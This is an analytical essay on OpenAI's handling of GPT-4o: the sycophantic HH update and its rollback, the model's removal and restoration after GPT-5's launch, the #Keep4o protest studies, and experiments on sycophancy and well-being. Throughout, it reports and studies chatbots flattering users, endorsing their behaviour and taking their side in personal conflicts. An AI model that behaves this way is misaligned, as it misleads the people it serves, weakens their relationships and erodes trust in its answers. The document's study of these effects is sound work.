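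Some of that skepticism may have been justified. The experimental part of the research lasted a month and involved 981 people, whereas an A/B test on ChatGPT can include far more. But the difficulty of measuring welfare also puts concerns about it at a disadvantage. OpenAI could see by the next day whether people had come back, but finding out whether they were better off took months of research, and colleagues could still reasonably dispute the answer.

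### The return to GG, and what OpenAI changed

Users began complaining about HH almost immediately. On X and Reddit, people baited it into absurd answers. According to To Vima, when one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realized. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day.

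Two things may explain why a version that won its test then met so much ridicule. The test averaged over ordinary users, most of whom probably never posted about the version, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Compliments may also be pleasant at first but grating after many repetitions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, is closer to the second explanation. It says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

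The rollback is evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the company withdrew HH within days even though that version had done better on daily return. A company that cared only about return visits might have waited for the public mockery to fade. But the flattery had become an embarrassment, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about a problem that drew less attention.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it called "more balanced". GG was presumably more balanced than HH, but it was still sycophantic. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. This is a different motive from engagement, though GG may well have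 been popular too.

When GPT-5 arrived in August, HH, the version that had embarrassed OpenAI in April, had been gone for more than three months. The GPT-4o that people protested to get back was therefore probably GG or a descendant of it, which was less extreme than HH but still a model whose updates Altman himself had called sycophantic.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. That last commitment directly addresses the April decision. OpenAI evidently built the tests, since it published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August.

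OpenAI also said it would change how it used feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is sensible, but OpenAI didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction. One obvious way is to check whether people keep coming back, which would detect flattery only if users eventually tired of it.

OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on users' choices or to take usage patterns out of its A/B tests. In the December 2025 memo that Schechner and colleagues describe, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals". The company has not published HH's A/B results, which would show how much HH increased daily return and whether people also spent longer in each session. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and on how it maintains engagement and encourages continued use, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with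 new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

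## Why did OpenAI bring GPT-4o back within days?

OpenAI most likely brought GPT-4o back because it had botched the launch of GPT-5 and wanted to placate angry subscribers. That motive explains why OpenAI acted so fast and why it restored the model alongside several other fixes. Revenue probably influenced who got GPT-4o back, since free users never did, though a shortage of computing power may also have mattered. The facts give the least support to the idea that OpenAI wanted to protect users who were attached to the model from suddenly losing it.

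### From the launch to the dinner

When GPT-5 launched on Thursday 7 August, OpenAI retired GPT-4o along with seven other models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. People on the Free and Plus plans lost GPT-4o without notice. According to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* (2025), OpenAI had said before the backlash that Pro, Team and Enterprise customers would still have older models through a "legacy models" setting. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* reports that Enterprise and Edu customers would keep them for 60 days.

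Users didn't all lose GPT-4o at once. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025) reports that a day after the launch, its writer had GPT-5 on his iPhone but still had GPT-4o on his Mac.

On Friday 8 August Altman took questions on Reddit, and complaints about GPT-4o soon filled the thread. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an evocative image and said OpenAI was "working on something now", according to TechRadar's *We hear you*. In another reply, which Willison timed at just before noon in California, he said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, reversing OpenAI's decision in about a day.

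Altman repeated the promise on X in a list of fixes, which Willison (2025) reposted in full. Plus subscribers could "choose to continue to use 4o" and would get double the GPT-5 message limits. OpenAI would "watch usage" as it considered how long to offer older models. The trouble was partly technical, because GPT-5's router had broken down for much of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

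In a second post that day, Altman said OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. He promised more ways to customize ChatGPT "while still encouraging healthy use", and warned of a "severe capacity challenge" in the coming week, as *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reports.

By Saturday GPT-5 had reached all Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). GPT-4o's return was patchier. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, posted on OpenAI's forum, Dana (2025) complained that the model had disappeared again on 9 August even for people who had turned it on, and that many Plus subscribers, including some in the Czech Republic, had never seen the setting. This is one customer's account, but such problems would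 be unsurprising in a change OpenAI had announced a day earlier. Dana also said that customer support had confirmed in writing in June that OpenAI would not remove any existing models when GPT-5 arrived.

On 10 August, Altman announced higher limits for GPT-5's reasoning model and published a long post about people's attachment to AI models. On the evening of 12 August, he wrote that GPT-4o was "back in the model picker for all paid users by default" and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model. Subscribers could also turn on a setting that restored o3 and GPT-4.1.

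On Thursday 14 August, Altman and other executives spoke to ten reporters at a dinner in San Francisco. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history and said the company was clearly doing damage control. According to an extract of The Verge's report in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, OpenAI had released an update to make GPT-5 warmer about an hour before the dinner, and Altman himself had decided to bring GPT-4o back quickly.

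### Why press accounts give different dates

Reports date GPT-4o's return to 8, 10, 12 or 13 August. Altman almost certainly announced it on the 8th, judging by reposts of his messages. Subscribers began to get the model through the hidden setting over the following days, which is why Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* says it came back "over the weekend".

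Platformer's column on the lessons of the backlash and a Gizmodo article excerpted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* (2025) both date the announcement to Sunday the 10th. Altman posted about the launch that day, but he had promised GPT-4o's return two days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) treats Tuesday's post as the restoration, which it may well have been for subscribers who had never found the setting. The date of 13 August probably comes from time zones, because a post made on Tuesday evening in California is dated Wednesday further east.

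The table shows who could use GPT-4o at each stage, combining the accounts of BGR, TechRadar and VentureBeat.

| Plan | Monthly price | OpenAI's plan at launch | After the 8 August announcement | After 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No access | No access | No access |
| Plus | $20 | No access | Through a setting | In the main menu |
| Team | $30 | Through a setting | Through a setting | In the main menu |
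| Pro | $200 | Through a setting | Through a setting | In the main menu |
| Enterprise and Edu | Not given | For 60 days | For 60 days | In the main menu |

For individuals, the reinstatement therefore cut the price of keeping GPT-4o from $200 a month to $20. Before the launch it had been free.

### What OpenAI said about its reasons

Turley said OpenAI had removed the older models for simplicity. In Heath's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, he explained that most people find it overwhelming to work out which model to use for which question, and that users had consistently asked OpenAI to choose for them. He added that cost "definitely" wasn't the reason.

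The complaint about the menu was reasonable, but it only explains why OpenAI took GPT-4o out of the main menu, not why it planned a hidden setting for Pro subscribers and not for Plus. A setting that people have to look for doesn't confuse anyone else. Turley said OpenAI had thought of Pro as the plan for power users and hadn't realized how many of them were on cheaper plans. This is plausible for a company with so many users, though also convenient to say after a mistake.

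Turley told Heath that not offering GPT-4o "at least in the interim" had been "a miss", and that he had been surprised by how strongly people felt about one model. He had thought GPT-5 addressed much of the criticism of GPT-4o, including criticism of its manner. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said it had also restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to newer models.

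There is no good evidence for some reports' claim that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August for safety reasons. The claim is a little plausible, given what OpenAI had just admitted about GPT-4o and emotional dependency, and its emphasis on GPT-5's lower sycophancy, which it probably saw as a benefit of the switch. But OpenAI removed eight models together, while the complaints about flattery were about GPT-4o. It also planned from the start to keep GPT-4o available to Pro and Team customers, and kept selling it to developers. If OpenAI had thought the model too dangerous for the public, it is unlikely to have promised it back to Plus subscribers a day later.

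### Altman on attachment

Altman's 10 August post was his fullest statement that week about what GPT-4o meant to people. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes its opening, where he said the attachment some people have to particular models feels "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He said OpenAI had been tracking this for about a year. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people "depended on in their workflows".

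*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes the rest of the post, in which Altman said he was giving his current thinking and not an official OpenAI position. He wrote that some people use AI in self-destructive ways, and that ChatGPT shouldn't reinforce the beliefs of someone who is prone to delusion. But subtler cases worried him more. He would be proud of the product if people got good advice and became more satisfied with their lives over the years, even if they relied on it heavily. He thought it would be bad if they felt better after each conversation while ChatGPT nudged them, without their noticing, away from their longer-term well-being, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to.

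This is a better standard than time spent or return rate, though it is much harder to measure. Altman thought AI would help measure it, since ChatGPT can ask people about their goals.

He didn't apply the standard to GPT-4o, though. He didn't say in the post whether the people who wanted the model back were better off with it, and he had already promised to restore it. The word "uneasy", repeated in headlines such as TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, described how he felt about a future in which many people trust ChatGPT with their most important decisions.

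At the dinner, Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). One percent of ChatGPT's 700 million users would be 7 million people, and even a tenth of that would be 700,000. Altman didn't say how OpenAI had arrived at the figure or what it counted as unhealthy. He said OpenAI would let people use ChatGPT as they wished, but not to the point where it accidentally exploited those in fragile mental states.

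Altman also said that hundreds of millions of people didn't feel they had a relationship with ChatGPT but "did get very used to" how it responded and to its validating certain things (Futurism, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up*). So within a week of the launch, he understood that validation was part of what people were used to, and not only for the small group who called GPT-4o a friend or partner.

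### Four explanations and what they predict

OpenAI may have wanted to protect its subscription revenue, respect adults' choices and the ways they already worked, spare users attached to GPT-4o a sudden loss, or repair a bad launch. It could have had several of these motives at once, but each would lead a company to restore the model somewhat differently.

| Explanation | Who would get GPT-4o | For how long | With what safeguards |
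|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting revenue | Subscribers who might cancel, and free users willing to pay | As long as enough subscribers use it | Few, unless the model causes a scandal |
| Respecting choice and workflows | Any adult who had relied on it, with the other removed models | Indefinitely, or until the end of a long notice period | Clear information about risks |
| Avoiding harm from sudden loss | The most attached users, whether or not they pay | For an announced transition period | Support for people at risk and help with moving on |
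| Repairing the launch | Whoever is complaining most loudly | Until GPT-5 improves and the anger fades | None in particular |

**Protecting revenue** fits well with how OpenAI restored access. Only paying customers got GPT-4o back, and OpenAI made the model's future depend on usage. Subscribers were also openly threatening the company's income. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that several people in the Reddit thread said they had already canceled.

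It is unclear whether cancellations would have lost OpenAI enough money to force it to bring GPT-4o back. If ChatGPT's roughly 20 million subscribers all paid $20 a month and 1% of them left, OpenAI would lose $4 million a month, or $48 million a year. That is about 0.24% of $20 billion, the annualized revenue that OpenAI expected to exceed by the end of 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported at the time. A 10% loss would be far more serious, at $480 million a year. OpenAI hasn't published the number of cancellations, and a day after the launch it could hardly have known how many people would eventually leave, though the threat may still have worried it.

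**Respecting users' choices and workflows** is the explanation closest to what OpenAI's executives said. Altman wrote in his post about users' attachment to AI models that OpenAI generally planned to "treat adult users like adults". Turley compared ChatGPT to macOS, which is simple for most people but lets experts change almost anything.

OpenAI's actions fit this explanation only in part. On 8 August it offered Plus subscribers GPT-4o but none of the other models it had removed. One former subscriber quoted by Daring Fireball had used GPT-4o for creative work, o3 for logic, o3-pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing, and was furious that OpenAI had deleted "a workflow of 8 models overnight". Bringing back GPT-4o restored only the creative part of that routine. OpenAI added o3 and GPT-4.1 four days later, but kept GPT-4.5 for Pro customers. If it had been thinking mainly about work, it would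 probably have restored the whole list at once instead of starting with the model that people were mourning.

Respecting people's routines would also require reasonable warning before any later removal. Platformer argued that people deserve at least several months. OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" without saying how much, and it later announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT 15 days in advance, according to its release notes. When it announced o3's retirement in May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice.

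**Avoiding harm to users who had suddenly lost GPT-4o** was a serious reason to restore it, whether or not it was OpenAI's reason. Willison relayed a point from Casey Fiesler, a professor who had commented on OpenAI's 4 August post. Fiesler's point was that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but that taking it away without warning could hurt people who already rely on it for that advice. Restoring even a flawed model for a while might therefore be the most responsible choice.

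OpenAI didn't restore GPT-4o in the way this would suggest. It set no transition period, and Altman's only condition was a paid plan. The break reminders and consultations with mental health experts that Turley mentioned applied to ChatGPT generally, and OpenAI had introduced the reminders before it removed GPT-4o. Most tellingly, OpenAI left out free users. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 fee left many vulnerable people "in the lurch". Perhaps the most attached users were already subscribers, since heavy use of a free account soon runs into its limits. That would weaken the objection, but anyone who depended on GPT-4o and couldn't afford Plus still had no access to it.

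The first decision is best explained as an attempt to **repair the launch**. Altman announced GPT-4o's return together with higher message limits, a repaired router and clearer labels showing which model was answering. All of these changes addressed complaints about GPT-5, and most had nothing to do with attachment to GPT-4o. The speed of the decision also fits this explanation, since OpenAI couldn't have studied the effects of the removal in a day but could read users' reactions on Reddit. Turley described the process similarly, saying that a company has to spend time where its power users are because usage data may not reflect how they feel.

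The need for a quick repair explains less of what OpenAI did on 12 August. By then it had fixed the router and was preparing a warmer GPT-5. It could have left GPT-4o available only through a setting and let interest fade, but it put the model back in the main menu for every paying customer. OpenAI also changed how it talked about GPT-4o's future. On 8 August Altman spoke of watching usage to decide how long to offer older models, and 9to5Mac expected GPT-4o to go eventually. By 12 August Turley said he would "love to keep it around" if there was no major reason to remove it.

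Perhaps OpenAI took this second step because it was still trying to regain people's trust after removing GPT-4o without warning. But it may also have learned how much some customers valued the model and seen no reason to keep disappointing them. VentureBeat wrote at the time that the change might placate frustrated users while continuing to fuel some people's emotional fixation on the models.

### Was leaving out free users about money or cost?

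The paywall is the strongest evidence for a revenue motive, but cost might explain it instead. OpenAI was short of computing power. Altman told reporters at the dinner that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models, and had better models it lacked the capacity to offer. ChatGPT had roughly 34 free users for every subscriber. If free users had chosen GPT-4o at the same rate as subscribers and used it as heavily, OpenAI would have needed about 35 times as much capacity for it.

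OpenAI did ration models by cost. Plus subscribers also paid, but they couldn't have GPT-4.5 back because, in Altman's words, "it costs a lot of GPUs".

But the cost argument is weaker for GPT-4o than those numbers suggest. A free user who couldn't choose GPT-4o would send the same question to GPT-5, which also needs chips to answer it, so the extra cost was the difference in cost between the two models, plus any capacity OpenAI had to reserve for the older one. OpenAI was already running GPT-4o for developers and for its more expensive plans. Turley had also said that cost wasn't why OpenAI removed the model, which hundreds of millions of people could use for free at the time. He did acknowledge that keeping old models running has a cost, and the surge in demand after the launch may have made capacity tighter than OpenAI had expected.

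The revenue and cost explanations are largely compatible here. A company that gives paying customers priority when it doesn't have enough chips for everyone is making a commercial decision about a real shortage. OpenAI had allowed Enterprise and Edu customers 60 days with the older models, and it could have offered free users a similar period with a low daily limit to cap the cost.

The paywall shows that OpenAI put paying customers first, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI set out to make money from users' attachment to GPT-4o. Altman's announcement told existing Plus subscribers, who under the original plan would have lost the model, that they could "continue" to use it. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had advertised Plus to free users as a way to get their old companion back. Still, free users who missed GPT-4o had to pay at least $20 a month to get it back in ChatGPT.

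### What the removal shows

OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o is evidence against the claim that the company was simply trying to keep people hooked on validation. OpenAI insiders credited the model with large increases in daily users, and GPT-5 was less agreeable by design. OpenAI still switched almost everyone to GPT-5, without first offering both models side by side for a few weeks to test the public's reaction.

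OpenAI may have expected GPT-5 to do better on engagement, so removing GPT-4o doesn't show that the company was indifferent to it. According to Platformer, OpenAI had assumed that almost everyone would be happy with an upgraded model. It may have been right about users overall. Turley said four or five days after the launch that usage was growing, and Altman said at the dinner that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Some of the growth probably came from curiosity, as Futurism suggested, since the headlines about GPT-5 would have drawn people in whether or not they liked it.

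If usage was rising, though, it gave OpenAI no obvious reason to bring GPT-4o back. Heath asked Turley why OpenAI would pay to run the old model if the numbers were fine without it. Turley replied that a great product has to serve both the average user and the power user, and that decisions driven by very near-term metrics usually "run a product into the ground". That principle is sensible and also consistent with a commercial motive, since many of the power users OpenAI had upset were paying for the product.

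## Who wanted GPT-4o back, and was its validation what they wanted?

Emotional attachment was one of the most common reasons people gave for wanting GPT-4o back. Others missed it as a writing partner, thought GPT-5 was worse, or objected to losing something they had paid for. Validation was probably part of the appeal, because in experiments people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side, even when it makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel. Users' preference for GPT-4o therefore shows that it gave them something they valued, but it is weak evidence that the model was good for them.

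### What the protesters wrote

Much of the protest took place on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a Syracuse University study, covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers sorted every post using ten categories they had developed from the users' own words. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, for example by treating GPT-4o as a companion. About 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency (roughly, relying on the model as a tool), and 6.3% showed both.

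Some of the other 73% of posts may also have come from people with an attachment. Nearly 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories, and many of those were presumably slogans or short pleas. Of the 611 posts that fitted at least one, about two-thirds showed attachment. That figure is probably too high, because anger at losing a choice wasn't one of the categories.

Even some of the "instrumental" posts were about feelings. One category in that group covers users who said the model gave them confidence, validated them or made them feel understood. The two researchers often disagreed about which posts it applied to. One found it in about 10% of posts and the other in about 4%, but both found it more often than the productivity category. The 13% therefore includes people who missed GPT-4o's validation as well as people who had lost a work tool.

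Lai also searched the posts for words about losing a choice. Posts with these words were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to discuss grief or friendship. Lai suggests that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. Some of this link is to be expected, since complaining that OpenAI took away a choice is already close to talking about rights. Still, complaints about choice don't seem to have been just another way of expressing grief.

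*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, ending a few weeks after GPT-4o's final retirement. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts into them. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyze gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count toward two reasons.

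| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

Relationships come first, but not by much. The order of the rows in the middle means little, because Wu hasn't finished checking the coding. In a sample of 200 posts, one human researcher's judgments matched the majority view of five AI models only moderately well for some reasons and better for others. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the reasons in the table.)

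In the week after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 posts on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum complained about a version of the product, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), at least 30.5% of these involved an emotional connection with the chatbot. That is close to Lai's 27%, although the forum and method were different.

None of these figures describes ChatGPT's users as a whole. People who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's study had belonged to subscribers, they would have been about 0.03% of the roughly 20 million subscribers ChatGPT had when GPT-4o was reinstated.

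The posts may not represent everyone who missed GPT-4o either. The most attached users were probably the most eager to post, which would exaggerate the role of attachment. But embarrassment could have the opposite effect, since demanding your rights as a customer is easier than admitting in public that you miss a chatbot. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to others stigmatizing GPT-4o's users.

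### Work, accessibility and accounts of benefit

Some people wanted GPT-4o back for reasons that had little to do with comfort. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction and found that it picked up symbolism and irony without prompting. The user complained that GPT-5 made things up and then pretended to have read the story, a claim that a writer can easily check.

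Others had built their work around the model. They had learned its quirks and how to phrase requests to get what they needed, and much of that effort was wasted when OpenAI removed it. One person in Lai's data, who used GPT-4o in a creative business, called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

The same person also called the model a "partner". Work and attachment often went together. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that mentioned personalized help or a shared history also mentioned trust or a relationship. PC Gamer's *Folks falling for LLM chatbots often end up with AI girlfriends 'unintentionally'* describes a study of 1,506 posts from a forum about AI companions. Many of the forum's members had started using a chatbot for a practical purpose and ended up with a companion they hadn't been looking for.

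Accessibility was part of the appeal for some users. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a person with ADHD who used ChatGPT to collect scattered thoughts, make sense of them and explain them to other people. This user admitted to depending on the chatbot and defended that as a relief after years without help. The account is about ChatGPT in general, but it suggests that a sudden change of model could disrupt much of the day for someone who relies on the chatbot to communicate.

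Many subscribers also felt that OpenAI had broken a deal. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. A subscriber who pays for a month's access to several models and loses most of them halfway through has a legitimate grievance, whether or not GPT-4o was good for anyone and even if the new model is better.

Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that many critics stressed GPT-5's performance and their own loss of autonomy, while Altman and GPT-5's supporters seemed to attribute the criticism mainly to emotional attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly suggests that research on AI companions supports seeing the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The posts suggest that this is too simple, because a person can grieve for a model and also be right that its successor is worse at reading short stories.

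Some users said GPT-4o had helped their mental health. One man said it had talked him out of suicide, and a user in Lai's data wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression". On r/ChatGPT, the share of posts about ChatGPT's positive effects that mentioned mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o's release to 41% afterward, while the share about productivity stayed at about 23%.

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously because the people who gave them know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. But they can't show how often GPT-4o helped, or whether a less flattering model would have helped as much. Someone in despair may need a patient and kind reply, but a model doesn't have to praise bad business plans to give one. None of the studies of the protest included users' conversations, so they can't show how much of the validation people missed was sycophantic.

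### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first compared advice from 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time, although the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case.

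Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-round live chat. Half talked with a sycophantic model that endorsed their behavior, and half with a model that disapproved of it. Afterward, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales.

People who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they thought its answers were better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received nonsycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic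 ones.

Another of the experiments helps to separate the effects of warmth and agreement. In it, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either did or didn't take their side, in a tone that was either warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Replies that took the reader's side made people more inclined to return to the chatbot, but a warmer tone made no significant difference to this or to how right they felt. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a kind chatbot that doesn't agree with everything, though a single reply gives people little chance to grow fond of a chatbot's manner.

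The preference for sycophancy may be weaker in real life than in these experiments. They compared sycophantic replies with ones that disapproved of the participant, and some people may simply have disliked hearing that they were wrong. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after one exchange, not whether they came back the next day.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the first problem by adding a neutral option. In one of its studies, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One took their side, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

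People who picked the version that automatically took their side tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This resembles what many protesters said about GPT-4o. Given a free choice, 45% of people preferred a version that didn't automatically take their side.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might be disempowering users, for example by validating their belief that others were persecuting them or by writing personal messages for them to send word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

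Some users clearly dislike sycophancy when they notice it. People raised serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions analyzed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Some worried that constant validation could encourage a person to cut off friends or family, and others no longer knew which of ChatGPT's answers to believe. But some people welcomed the validation and compared it to psychotherapy.

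Together, the experiments make it likely that sycophancy contributed to GPT-4o's popularity. They can't show how much, because none of them compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. Most also tested reactions to a few minutes of conversation, while many of the protesters had been using GPT-4o for months.

### Did heavier use make people worse off?

People can prefer things that aren't good for them, so studies that tried to measure well-being are useful. The best known are the survey and the experiment in OpenAI's research with MIT.

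*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, including some of its heaviest users. The survey took place in November 2024, nine months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from the heavy users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. Both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond.

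*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that some OpenAI staff dismissed as too small. The researchers asked 981 participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Even after the researchers allowed for differences in starting scores, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also socialized less and showed more signs of compulsive use.

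But the researchers didn't assign people to spend more or less time, so loneliness may still have led to the heavier use. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week. She feels lonelier, sees fewer friends and spends her evenings talking to ChatGPT. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't account for this, because the breakup came later. The breakup may also have sent her to ChatGPT, and the long conversations may then have kept her away from her friends. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab both acknowledged in their summaries that the study couldn't establish causation for factors such as how long people used the chatbot.

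Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less, but holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The effects of the chatbot's manner are easier to study, because the researchers assigned it at random. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who used text. For a given amount of daily use, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent at the end. This seems to count against the idea that a warmer chatbot makes people more dependent, but the comparison could make the voice look better than it is. At six minutes a day, for example, it matches typical users of the engaging voice with unusually heavy users of text.

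Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) later tested warmth more systematically in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Meta's AI model Llama that ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotion and showed an interest in building a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks.

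In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more interested in having an AI companion. They didn't find the friendly versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the cold ones. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular and produced the most attachment.

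In a similar trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o over three weeks or had none. People who talked to the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The researchers think the chatbot changed people's expectations by making them feel understood with so little effort.

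These trials are better evidence of cause than the correlation with heavy use, and they found little or no average effect on well-being. But they lasted only three or four weeks, while GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people.

### Does choosing GPT-4o show that it served its users?

How strongly users' choice of GPT-4o suggests that it served them depends on the kind of choice they made. A man who has quarreled with his brother and picks the reply that says he was right is choosing in the moment. If he has tried other models, knows that GPT-4o tends to side with the user, and still wants it a month later, he has made a considered choice. Whether the choice is good for him is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whether he and his brother are speaking again.

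Preference training uses choices people make in the moment, and so did most of the experiments on sycophancy. Subscribers who selected GPT-4o after 12 August 2025 made a choice closer to a considered one, because GPT-5 was in the same menu, many of them had already tried it, and GPT-4o's flattery had been notorious since April.

They may still have underestimated its influence on them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people working on technical problems rated more and less sycophantic chatbots as similarly helpful and reliable, and seem to have largely missed the difference. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters people may still not notice it when the chatbot agrees with them about their brother.

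The case for respecting the choice is nevertheless strong. A woman who lives alone and talks to GPT-4o in the evenings knows what she would do otherwise, and she might not spend that time with friends. OpenAI knows much less about her life and has its own commercial interests. The trials haven't found that friendly or sycophantic chatbots damage the average person's mental health over a few weeks. And if a company discounts users' views because they are attached to a model, those who value it most have the least say in what happens to it, which an adult could reasonably find insulting.

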